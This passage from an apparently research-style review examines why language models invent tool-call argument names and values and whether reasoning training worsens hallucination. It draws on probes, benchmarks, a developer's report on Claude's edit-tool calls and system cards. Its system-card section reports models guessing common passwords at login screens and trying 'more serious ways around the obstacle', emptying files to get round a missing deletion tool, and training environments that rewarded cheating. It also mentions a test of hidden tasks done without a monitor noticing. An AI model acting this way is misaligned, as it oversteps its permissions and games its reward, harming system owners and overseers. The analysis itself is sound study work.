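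A simple, direct test of reasoning would be to give Qwen-3.5-9B the renamed schemas with thinking mode on and off, and count the invented names. To test reasoning training, researchers could measure a model's habits before and after it. If the training strengthened those habits without improving attention to the schema, the model should invent more names only where its habits conflict with the schema.

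### Signs of a conflict inside the model

Qi and colleagues also looked for the conflict in the models' activations. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's activations whether the schema matched its habit. The probe used the activations at the last input token, before the model wrote any of the call. For argument names, it was right 79% of the time in Llama 8B and 77% in Qwen 9B. For tool choice, it was right 87% and 86% of the time.

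Qi and colleagues ran three controls to check whether the probe scored well for uninteresting reasons. When they randomly shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected. When they removed the schema and left only the request, accuracy fell to between 51% and 53%, so the probe's original accuracy didn't come from the requests alone.

The third control tested whether the probe detected unfamiliar wording rather than a conflict. For a model that expected a weather tool named "fetch_weather_info", Qi and colleagues used two new names that differed from it by about the same number of characters. "geo_obs_historical" conflicts with the model's habit, while "retrieve_weather_data" is new but fits it. In Llama 8B, the average conflict score was 0.24 for the expected names, 0.41 for new names that fit and 0.81 for new names that didn't. Unfamiliar wording therefore explains some of the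 signal but not most of it. Qi and colleagues report this control only for tool names, so the probe for argument names may depend more on novelty.

The probe's score also helped predict errors among requests where the schema and habit conflicted. When one call had an invented argument name and another did not, the faulty call had the higher score about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a correlation, and proving cause would require changing the strength of a habit while keeping the schema fixed, which Qi and colleagues acknowledge they could not do.

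### Directing attention to the schema

EscapeGuard, the remedy that Qi and colleagues propose, uses the probes while the model is running. A language model's attention scores determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. When the probe's conflict score $P$ exceeds 0.6, EscapeGuard adds a bonus to the attention scores of the tokens in the tool definitions:

$$\text{bonus} = 1.8 \times \frac{P - 0.6}{1 - 0.6}$$

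While the model is choosing a tool, the bonus goes to the tokens in all the tool names and descriptions. Once the model has named a tool, the bonus goes to the tokens in that tool's schema. At a conflict score of 0.8, the bonus is 0.9. Attention weights are exponential in attention scores, so each of those tokens then counts about 2.5 times as much relative to the rest of the text. Below the threshold, the model runs as usual.

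The table shows average error rates among right-tool calls on four benchmarks with standard names, before and after adding EscapeGuard.

| Model | Invented names | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8.7% → 3.5% | 7.3% → 6.5% |
| Llama 70B | 6.4% → 2.6% | 5.8% → 5.2% |
| Qwen 9B | 7.3% → 2.4% | 6.2% → 5.6% |
| Qwen 27B | 4.3% → 3.0% | 4.7% → 4.0% |

In the two smaller models, invented names fell by 60% or more, but wrong values fell by only about 10%. This makes sense because the schema contains the correct name but usually not the correct value, which is usually in the conversation.

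EscapeGuard reduced argument errors less when the arguments had new names. On those requests, it cut Llama 8B's overall failure rate from 46.2% to 29.6%, but nearly all of the improvement came from the model choosing the right tool more often. Argument errors among right-tool calls fell only from 26.8% to 24.0%. Because more calls used the right tool, the number of requests that failed because of an argument rose from about 197 to 222 per 1,000. Most of the remaining argument errors were wrong values (20.6% of right-tool calls) rather than invented names (5.2%).

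### Habits, or names that carry less information

Habit alone doesn't easily explain a high rate of wrong values after renaming, because the user's request still contains the right values. The new names may also be less helpful. In one of the study's examples, "date" becomes "temporal_ref", which is less clear about what to write, regardless of which names the model is used to.

Models do use the information in argument names. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) had five models choose between two email tools that differed in one argument name. When one tool had "recipient_id" in place of "to", the models picked it only 1% to 10% of the time, presumably because the name suggests an internal identifier rather than an address. With "receiver", they picked it 35% to 51% of the time. It is reasonable to avoid a tool that seems to require an identifier the user hasn't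 given.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced argument names with meaningless labels such as p1 and p2, and all three small models it tested followed the schema less often. The labels were both unfamiliar and uninformative, so either property could explain the result.

Outside tool use, *ALIAS* (2026) found that renaming lowered a Qwen model's accuracy by 4.9 points on formal software specifications. The model had never seen these specifications, so memory could not have caused the drop. A drop after renaming therefore does not prove that a model is relying on habit. The steady rise in errors with habit strength is better evidence, though the requests with the strongest habits may also be those whose usual names were the most informative.

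Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, instead changed tool and argument names to ones the model was likely to generate. They gave a small model the description of each tool or argument, sampled 32 names, and chose the name with the most close variants among the samples. Errors in which models named plausible but nonexistent tools fell by 80%.

Renaming improved arguments much less than tool choice. On 105 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right tool on 72 after the renaming, up from 61, but supplied the right set of arguments on 19, up from 18. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the arguments right on 71 of the same tasks with the original names. Lee and colleagues' result suggests that unfamiliar names explain only a small part of why weak models fill in arguments less accurately than strong ones.

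### Disturbances that leave the argument names alone

In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong and colleagues changed almost everything except the names of tools and arguments. They first sorted one tool-using model's argument errors into five classes. They then took 600 runs from each of four models, none of which is a reasoning model. They applied 15 changes to the schemas, user requests and tool results, and compared the new calls with the original ones.

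| Class of failure | What raised it most | Failure rate under that disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Value departs from the task | removing a value from the request | 42% to 59% |
| Value breaks the schema's specification | giving the wrong data type in the schema | 21% to 24% |
| Missing argument | removing the arguments' descriptions (in three of four models) | 5% to 22% |
| Unrequested optional setting | no consistent cause | at most 12.5% under any disturbance |
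| Invented argument name | no consistent cause | at most 3.7% under any disturbance |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that invented names come mainly from the model itself, while faults in the input cause most of the other errors. In one of their cases, a user asks for page 5 of a discussion board. The model takes the value 5 from the request but invents the argument name "page_size", and the tool rejects the call because it has no such argument.

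The renaming study supports this conclusion but adds a condition: invented argument names become common when the schema's names differ from those the model usually uses. Removing, swapping or reordering descriptions doesn't change the argument names in the schema, so a model can still get them right by using its usual names.

The results for removed values are more direct evidence about invention. When the request lacked a value, a model could match the original call only by guessing the value, inferring it from something else or looking it up. Xiong and colleagues found that models often made up a value and called the tool anyway. But the rates of 42% to 59% overstate the effect of the missing value, because some calls differed from the original for other reasons. GPT-4o-mini's values departed from the task in 20% of runs when only the capitalisation style of the keys in the tool's results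 changed.

Among the four models, those that invented names more often did not get values wrong more often. ToolLLaMA-v2 invented a name in at most 0.33% of runs under any disturbance, but when the request lacked a value, its values departed from the task in 55% of runs. Qwen2.5-Plus invented names most often, but when the request lacked a value, its values departed from the task least often, in 42% to 44% of runs. A developer who sees few schema errors in a model's calls therefore can't assume that the model rarely makes up values.

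## Reports from developers and working systems

Invented arguments also occur in ordinary work, where nobody has withheld a value or renamed a tool to provoke them. A developer's investigation can show that the failure happens and sometimes what conditions trigger it. A single report can't show how common the failure is, because developers rarely write about the thousands of calls that ran normally. It also can't establish the cause if the model's training is secret.

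Companies that build models can test every version they have made on hundreds of prompts. They publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. But they choose the tests and grade their own models.

### Extra fields in an edit tool

In July 2026, Armin Ronacher, a software developer who works on a coding harness called Pi, published the report that bears most directly on stronger models. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 calling Pi's edit tool with fields that its schema does not define. The older Claude models did not do this. Anthropic had presented Sonnet 5, which was new at the time, as an upgrade with gains in agentic work.

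Pi's tool takes a file path and a list of edits, each with the text to find and the text to put in its place. A faulty call looks like this:

```
edit(path="bookings.py",
     edits=[{oldText: "...", newText: "...", requireUnique: true}])
```

The key "requireUnique" is an invented argument name, like "notify" in the Rossi's call. Other calls had "matchCase", "notes", "cost", or a second pair of fields, "oldText2" and "newText2". In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were exactly right, but Pi rejected the calls and prompted the model to retry.

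The failure depended heavily on what had come before the call. For Opus 4.8, Ronacher reports the following:

| Condition | Calls with extra fields |
|---|---|
| Fresh, single request to edit a file | none |
| Continuing one user's session | about 20% |
| Same session, earlier thinking removed | about half that rate |
| Same session, strict mode on | none |

Ronacher could reproduce the problem only with another developer's session records, so the 20% applies to one user's history, not to Opus 4.8 in general. The failures came after the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and written a multi-line edit, so a benchmark of single requests would probably miss them.

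Only the third row concerns reasoning. Ronacher removed the model's earlier thinking from the session, which is different from switching off thinking mode before the next call. This also shortened the context, which may itself explain the improvement. The improvement may also be partly chance, since he doesn't say how many runs he made. If he made 50 under each condition, failures fell from about 10 to 5, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in six.

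The strict-mode result is easier to accept, since strict mode blocks undeclared keys whatever the model's habits.

### A forgiving harness as a possible cause

Ronacher's strongest hypothesis is that the newer models picked up the habit during reinforcement learning. He suspects that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code, its own coding harness, or in something very similar. He looked through Claude Code's compressed code and found that it tolerates a lot of mistakes. It accepts alternative names for arguments, converts values to the right type, and silently drops keys it doesn't recognise.

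If a model adds a useless field while training in such a harness, the edit still works and the model still gets its reward, so training does not discourage the extra field. The stricter reward used to train Tool-N1 would have penalised it.

That explains why a habit of adding fields could survive training. To explain where the habit comes from, Ronacher points to the edit tool in Claude Code, which takes a path, an old string, a new string and one optional setting, "replace_all". He guesses that the models have learned to add an optional setting after the text of an edit. Pi's schema has no such setting, so they make one up, with a different name each time.

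The guess fits "requireUnique" and "matchCase", which sound like text-matching settings. It fits "notes" and "cost" less well. The keys "oldText2" and "newText2" look more like an attempt to add a second replacement, which the list of edits already allows.

Pi's format may also be harder to write. The model apparently has to write the whole list of edits, including long passages of code, as structured text inside a single argument. The extra fields appear just after such a passage, where the model must either close the edit or add another field. But the older Claude models used the same tool without adding fields, so the format's difficulty can't by itself explain the change between generations.

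Testing four versions of the tool would separate the two explanations: a nested and a flat version with Pi's argument names, and the same two with Claude Code's. If the extra fields disappeared in both flat versions, nesting would be the main problem. If they disappeared in both versions with Claude Code's names, the main problem would be that the model had learned those names. Ronacher reports no such test. The code he read shows what Claude Code tolerates, but only Anthropic knows what its models were trained on.

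The case is also weak evidence about capability as such. Ronacher tested every Codex model from OpenAI that he had access to, which excluded GPT-5.6, and found no similar regression. In *Better Models*, a short reply with the same title, Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI trains its models to use a different editing method, apply_patch. So OpenAI's models were not trained on Pi's tool either, yet they used it without adding fields. Perhaps their training penalises malformed calls, or perhaps OpenAI's servers block undeclared keys while the model is writing, but an outside observer could not tell which.

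Ronacher also left out Claude Fable, because he wasn't sure whether Anthropic's safety filters would silently redirect his requests to Opus. He found that two newer models did worse than their predecessors with one tool. This doesn't establish that the problem grows with each increase in ability, and Qi and colleagues found in their renaming study that larger models made fewer errors when a schema conflicted with their learned patterns.

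Willison asks whether harnesses such as Pi should now include several edit tools and give each model the one it handles best. Strict mode is a simpler remedy, but Anthropic limits how complex a tool definition can be in that mode, and requests over the limit fail. Ronacher presumes this limit is why Claude Code doesn't use strict mode.

Dropping unknown keys, as Claude Code does, avoids the failed call but can remove a condition on the edit. Suppose a model adds "requireUnique" so that the edit goes through only if the old text occurs once in the file. The harness discards that condition and makes the edit, and the model continues as though the condition had applied. Pi rejects the call, which requires an extra attempt but lets the model know that the setting doesn't exist.

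### Requests with a tool or an attachment missing

Anthropic's system cards cover a different failure, which the company calls input hallucination, where the model is wrong about what it has been given. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran two tests of 500 prompts each. In the first, a user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but no tool for doing so is connected. In the second, part of the prompt is missing. It might mention an attachment that isn't there, contain an unfilled template placeholder, or refer to an earlier conversation that never took place. The model passes if it points out what is missing instead of making it up.

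Neither the missing-tool test nor the missing-context test counts invented arguments. The missing-tool test measures tool hallucination and is close to the no-tool task in *The Reasoning Trap*. The missing-context test is more like a booking request that omits the party size, but a model can fail it without calling any tool, by inventing the contents of an attachment.

The Mythos Preview card gives the results as a chart. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, lists the values for that model and its best predecessor. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), a news report, adds the values for the later Opus 4.7. The table shows the share of prompts on which each model did not hallucinate.

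| Model | Missing tool | Missing context |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier Claude model | 61.8% (Haiku 4.5) | 80.8% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 91.8% |

The scores of around 90% in the news report are the percentages of prompts on which there was no hallucination, though the report at one point calls them hallucination rates. Opus 4.7 therefore hallucinated on roughly 10% of the missing-tool prompts and 8% of the others.

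Anthropic also read some of the responses and found that earlier models often wrote out a tool call together with a made-up result, as if a shell or database had run. Mythos Preview consistently replied that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

The improvement is large, but the test exaggerates it because Anthropic selected prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. If two models each hallucinated on 10% of ordinary requests, but on different ones, a test built from the first model's failures would give that model a score near zero and the second a score near 100%, even though they are equally reliable. Comparisons with Opus 4.6 are therefore of little use, including the result that the small Haiku 4.5 beat it on missing tools. Comparing Mythos Preview with Haiku 4.5 is fairer because Anthropic didn't choose the prompts for either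 model's failures, and the gap is still 23 percentage points.

The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview is smaller. If both answered the same 500 prompts, chance alone would produce a gap as large as theirs about 3% of the time on missing tools and about 22% of the time on missing context.

These results are some evidence against a general claim that reasoning training makes models use tools they don't have. Anthropic's models also go through reinforcement learning, yet the newer ones did much better when a tool was missing. Anthropic doesn't say what caused the improvement. It could have come from training the models to admit when something is missing, in which case reasoning training may still make them more likely to use missing tools. The two tests also compare different models, not the same model at different effort settings. The same card varies the thinking budget in a separate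 test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing.

A single exchange also doesn't show whether an agent will misuse another tool when the one it needs is missing. During the training of Mythos Preview, a bug left the file-deletion tool out of a task that involved deleting files. The model emptied the files instead, which produced a valid solution. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such a workaround could teach a model to ignore implied restrictions. Neither a schema check nor a hallucination test would have flagged the workaround, because the model hadn't invented a tool or a value.

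### The audit of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one of the strongest models available. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards. The card's honesty section doesn't include the missing-tool or missing-context test, so it has no score to compare with those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

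It does report input hallucination as part of an automated audit. One Claude model plays the user, sets up simulated tools and probes the model being tested in about 4,100 sessions. Another Claude model then scores the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Input hallucination here means misrepresenting the contents of files, tool results or earlier user messages. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous models.

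The audit can rank models, but it gives no error rate. The judge scores every session for every behaviour, even irrelevant ones, and Anthropic warns that the absolute values are hard to interpret. The definition also doesn't clearly cover every invented argument. A model that fills in a party size of 2 has made up a value, but it hasn't necessarily misrepresented anything the user wrote. Although the model playing the user can change the tested model's thinking and effort settings, the card doesn't break down the input-hallucination scores by setting.

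Neither the audit nor the section on honesty gives a rate of invented argument names or ungrounded values for Mythos 5.1. The news report on Opus 4.7 includes OpenAI figures that put hallucination in OpenAI's models at 5.8% with web browsing and 10.9% without, but these are shares of responses that contain incorrect information. They don't measure invented arguments, because a response can be accurate after a bad tool call or inaccurate after a correct one.

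### Login screens without a login

One result in the same card does concern made-up values. In a small fraction of the computer-use tasks used to train Mythos 5.1, the model started at a login screen, but the prompt contained no suitable username or password. Anthropic found that training on these tasks encouraged the model to guess common credentials such as "admin" and "admin123". The model types by calling a tool, so a guessed password is an ungrounded argument value.

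Anthropic then built a test from environments that had not shown this flaw in training. All its production models, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess the login in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways around the obstacle.

Anthropic saw that its own reinforcement learning had rewarded inventing a value, whereas Ronacher had to infer what Anthropic's training might tolerate. But the test can't show whether stronger models guess more, because every model guessed every time. The flaw in Mythos 5.1's training also can't explain the behaviour of models Anthropic trained earlier, unless their training included similar tasks.

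Guessing a password also differs from assuming that a table is for two, because the model may well be knowingly guessing and the login screen rejects a wrong guess at once. Anthropic has some evidence that models can register when they are making something up. It used a method that translates a model's internal activations into words, and some readings from an early version of Mythos 5.1 described material as fabricated while the model was presenting it as real. The readings came mostly from transcripts that Anthropic had already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how often this happens.

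The overall rate can be very low even when the rate at login screens is 100%, because few tasks show a login screen without supplying a login. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training tasks, an automated check for clear-cut misuse of credentials, including unsuccessful attempts, flagged 0.43% of runs. Anthropic's wider review found that about half of its computer-use environments rewarded some form of cheating or left an opening for it. The company has withdrawn those environments from future training until it can fix them, and has added tasks that discourage the behaviour.

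## Reasoning, hallucination and reliability beyond tool calls

Most research on whether reasoning makes models hallucinate involves no tools, so its relevance to tool arguments depends on where the model has to find the answer. Many hallucination tests ask for facts that a model can only remember from its training, whereas the value of a tool argument usually comes from the conversation or an earlier tool result. Other tests ask questions that have no answer, which is closer to a user asking to book a restaurant table without giving the party size.

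### The figures that started the debate

The debate began in April 2025 with OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*. OpenAI compared the two new reasoning models with an earlier one, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Correct share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

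OpenAI published the first two columns of figures. The other two follow from them if both rates are percentages of all the questions, which seems likely because they don't add up to 100%. If so, o3 answered about 29 more questions per 100 than o1, with 12 more correct answers and 17 more hallucinated ones.

The comparison can't show what reasoning does to a model, because o1 already reasoned before answering. Willison (2025), who reproduced the figures, found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of the test.

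OpenAI's newer models do better on at least one kind of question that doesn't require remembering facts. *HalluWorld* tests models on situations described in the prompt. On its questions about the record of a coding agent's session, o3-mini was wrong 21.0% of the time, o4-mini 14.2%, o3 10.2% and GPT-5.5 5.9%. GPT-5.4 wrote these questions, which may favour similar models.

### Reasoning training and remembered facts

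*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compares reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two sets of short factual questions. The four models trained by fine-tuning on worked examples and then reinforcement learning became more accurate on both sets. Models with only one of those stages tended to become less accurate. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey, counts 12 pairs of models in this research and reports that all three with reinforcement learning alone became less accurate on TriviaQA.

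The 2025 paper concludes that complete training reduces hallucination and partial training increases it. But it measures accuracy, which treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" alike. This matters because accuracy and hallucination can rise together, as the figures for o1 and o3 show.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) counts untruthful answers instead and reaches a different conclusion. On all three of its benchmarks, models hallucinated far more after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long written reasoning. One of its comparisons is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which went through both stages. Both papers can be right if training with both stages helps a model answer more questions correctly but also makes it less likely to say that it doesn't know.

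Neither paper isolates the effect of reasoning. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* points out that the data, rewards and optimisation method all change together between the models in a pair. A developer who can afford both stages probably also has better data.

Whether training was complete or partial doesn't predict results with tools very well either. The model in *The Reasoning Trap* had reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, so it counts as partially trained. The same is true of the main Tool-N1 models, which got better at filling in arguments.

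### More thinking about facts the model knows

Giving the same model more time to think can help it use facts it has learned. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist and offer two names. Most of the description fits both people, but one fact rules out one of them. For example, a model might have to choose between Einstein and Fermi for a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately, to check whether a model that chose the wrong name could answer those correctly.

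| Model | Errors, less thinking | Errors, more thinking | Errors where it knew both facts, less thinking | Errors where it knew both facts, more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90% | 6.22% | 18.99% | 2.62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning off, then on) | 37.23% | 10.56% | 34.46% | 6.04% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.76% | 10.26% | 7.91% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.50% | 3.15% | 2.01% | 2.59% |

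The last two columns cover a different group of questions at each setting, because thinking also changed how many of the separate facts a model got right. For Sonnet, this group grew from 2,233 to 2,523 questions while its errors fell from 424 to 66, so the improvement didn't come from leaving out hard questions.

The evidence of a benefit is weaker for the other two models. If the two sets of answers are independent, chance would produce a difference as large as GPT-5.2's about 7% of the time and one as large as Gemini's about 13% of the time. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may partly explain its low error rates.

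Much of this benefit may not carry over to tool arguments. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, Sonnet made only five errors with less thinking and none with more. A model booking a table for six has the same advantage if the user has already given the number. The test also forces a choice between two names, so it can't show whether thinking would lead a model to admit that it doesn't know.

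Models can still make errors when the prompt contains the information they need. In a second test, the same researchers asked 500 everyday questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. These errors resemble those with the renamed tools, where a model follows its habit despite the schema. The everyday test used only one setting per model, so it doesn't show whether more thinking would help.

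### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions, such as those that lack necessary details, have a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. Fine-tuning models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, which such models are explicitly trained on. Making models larger helped little.

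This is the closest parallel outside tool use to the finding in *The Reasoning Trap*, and it covers far more models. Questions that lack necessary details also resemble the booking without a party size. But the 24% is an average over all kinds of questions and concerns fine-tuning, so it doesn't conflict with the gains from switching reasoning on in the biomedical tool tests.

Models may fail to abstain even when they have detected a problem with the question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal representation of whether a question is solvable but often don't act on it. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure from earlier research, in which models detect early on that a question lacks a premise, then speculate at length about what the user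 meant. Asking the user would be more helpful.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) ask models about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of over two trillion tokens of text. A response counts as a hallucination unless the model abstains. The table shows hallucination rates on made-up terms for four kinds of question.

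| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where is it from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6% | 10.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |

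Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more, but they compare different models. Gemma 3 12B, which isn't a reasoning model, had the highest rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, although Jung and Gonen list it separately as a proprietary model, and it did better than both models they class as reasoning models.

Only the GPT-OSS rows compare the same model with more and less reasoning, and its hallucination rate fell with more reasoning. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, which excludes unfinished responses. At medium effort, GPT-OSS often reasoned for so long that it ran out of tokens, and the questions where this happened may have been the ones most likely to produce a hallucination.

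The type of question mattered more than effort did. At low effort, GPT-OSS rarely went wrong when asked whether a term existed, but it usually made something up when asked where the term came from, a question that presumes the term is real. A tool schema with a required `party_size` argument also presumes that a value exists. A similar effect on tool calls is plausible by analogy, but the study doesn't test it.

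Some of the low rates may reflect false caution. The models that abstained most often on made-up concepts, including Qwen2.5-7B, also tended to abstain more on real ones.

*HalluWorld* comes closer to an agent's situation. It asks about a coding session, and the correct answer to some questions is "cannot determine". GPT-5.5 and o3 each got 23.1% of these wrong, although GPT-5.5, the newer model, did better on the other questions. Accuracy on these questions didn't consistently rise or fall with more reasoning. GPT-5.5 got 80.8% right with reasoning off, 76.9% at medium effort and 84.3% at high effort. The researchers suggest that reasoning interferes with abstention, but the drop at medium effort is only four questions out of about 104.

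### Answers that depend on the context

When the prompt contains everything a model needs, the effect of thinking varies with the task. *HalluWorld* has three settings: small grid worlds with rooms and objects, chess positions, and records of coding sessions. The table gives the error rates of two models with thinking off and with thinking set to medium effort.

| Setting | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, medium | Claude Sonnet 4.6, off | Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium |
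|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Chess | 48.3% | 0.3% | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| Coding sessions | 13.6% | 5.9% | 20.8% | 17.8% |

In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5's error rate returned to 4.8% at high effort, while Sonnet's rose to 8.1% at maximum. Most of Sonnet's increase came from questions about cause and effect, such as which parts of a room an agent can still cross after the water has risen for several steps. Its error rate on those questions rose from 19.7% with thinking off to 25.0% at low effort and 27.1% at maximum, so most of the increase came from turning thinking on, and longer thinking added little.

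This harm did not recur elsewhere in the benchmark. On cause-and-effect questions about chess, thinking reduced Sonnet's error rate from 49% to 44% and GPT-5.5's from 43% to 1%. On cause-and-effect questions about coding sessions, Sonnet's accuracy rose from 89.6% with thinking off to 95.3% at maximum effort. Anyone claiming that thinking generally makes models invent consequences would have to explain why it happened only in the grid worlds.

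The benefits in the table are probably too large, because the researchers allowed only 256 tokens for an answer without thinking but 16,000 tokens of reasoning with it. Working out a chess position after several dozen moves takes more than 256 tokens. Turning thinking off in an ordinary chat doesn't impose that limit.

The coding sessions are the closest to tool use, because an agent has to take file paths and other values from this kind of record. The results on these sessions suggest that thinking helps a model read its context correctly. But the models answered questions about someone else's session and never wrote a tool call, so the test doesn't measure how often they would put a wrong path in one.

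### False statements in the context

A hallucinated value can also cause later errors. If an agent invents the identifier "rossi_001" and repeats it in a note to itself, it may treat the identifier as a fact in the next step. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tests how models handle such false material. The researchers took 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, and added a short passage to each. One version of the passage was true, and the others each contained a false statement. No version revealed the answer.

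Eighteen models lost an average of 7.7 percentage points of accuracy when the passage was false. GPT-5.2 lost the most, at 16.9 points. The researchers describe a trap in which stronger models are more vulnerable to false context. But a stronger model has more correct answers to lose, so the table also shows each loss as a share of the model's accuracy with the true passage.

| Model | With true passage | With false passage | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
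|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 16.9 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 46.4% | 12.1 | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 16% |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.3% | 22.4% | 9.9 | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.1% | 15.7% | 5.4 | 26% |

The general pattern disappears when losses are measured this way. Across all 18 models, accuracy with the true passage has a correlation of 0.69 with points lost, but only 0.07 with the share lost. Two of the weakest models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral 7B, lost about as large a share as GPT-5.2. The pattern still holds within two model families. The share lost rises with size in Qwen3, and from 7% to 15% between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. In Qwen2.5, it is about 15% at every size.

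Larger models also challenged the false statement more often. Qwen2.5-1.5B explicitly corrected it in 8% of responses and Qwen2.5-72B in 26%. GPT-5.2 did so in only 4%, but its responses averaged about 45 tokens, compared with 415 for Qwen3-235B, which made the most corrections. GPT-5.2 may therefore have rejected the statement without mentioning it.

The type of false statement mattered too. Passages that misreported a condition of the task hurt performance most, while those that brought in outdated scientific theories had almost no effect. A misreported condition is the closest equivalent to a wrong value in a tool result. Some of the loss may reflect a useful habit, because an agent normally has to trust what its tools return. However, *PHRBENCH* compares models of different sizes and doesn't vary the thinking time of any one model, so it provides no evidence that reasoning makes models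 more or less likely to accept false statements.

### Average accuracy and reliability

All these tests report averages, which can hide how reliable a model is. One model might solve the same half of its tasks every time, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 50%, but if they try every task three times, the first solves 50% of the tasks all three times and the second only 12.5%. A user can learn which tasks to give the first model, but can't avoid the second model's failures this way. Reasoning can raise the average without making a model more reliable, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the ambiguous requests in the simulated car.

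Reliability also falls with the length of a task. Suppose every step has the same small chance of a mistake that ruins the whole task, and an agent completes 100-step tasks half of the time. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 32 steps, and at least 99% of the time only on tasks of a single step. Halving the chance of a mistake at each step would raise the limits for 50% and 80% success to 200 and about 64 steps, but the limit for 99% would still be only two steps. A model can therefore improve a great deal on average and remain unsuitable for long tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

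In practice, the chance of a mistake may not stay constant. *HalluWorld* questioned 13 models at different points in a journey through a grid world, and all of them made more errors towards the end. The median error rate rose by 5.1 percentage points with each fifth of the journey when models saw only a description of the current state, and by 6.6 points when they had the whole conversation of moves and observations. In the second condition, almost all of the rise came from worlds with many zones to keep track of.

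Having that conversation still lowered some models' overall error rates. GPT-5.5's fell from 40.7% to 27.4%, and those of o3, o4-mini and o3-mini fell by three to four percentage points. The error rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rose by about one point, which is within the range of chance. GPT-5.4-mini had chosen all the moves, so the result shows how well models use a long record of actions, but not how they would do if they chose the actions themselves.

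## Explanations proposed for the link, and how well each is supported

Researchers and developers have proposed several ways reasoning could lead a model to invent arguments. The model may treat a likely value as a known one. Its training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks but never for asking questions. It may follow patterns learned in training instead of the schema, or lose track of the tool definitions during long reasoning. Part of the apparent effect may also come from how researchers count errors. These explanations predict different errors, so an intervention that removes only one kind can help distinguish them.

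### A guess that later reasoning treats as fact

*Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) attributes invented arguments to next-token training, which teaches models to produce a likely continuation whether or not the text determines it. If a user says "Set an alarm to wake me up" and the tool requires a time, the most likely continuation is a time of day, even though the user gave none. The paper doesn't test this explanation, which applies to every language model and so doesn't by itself imply that better reasoners invent more.

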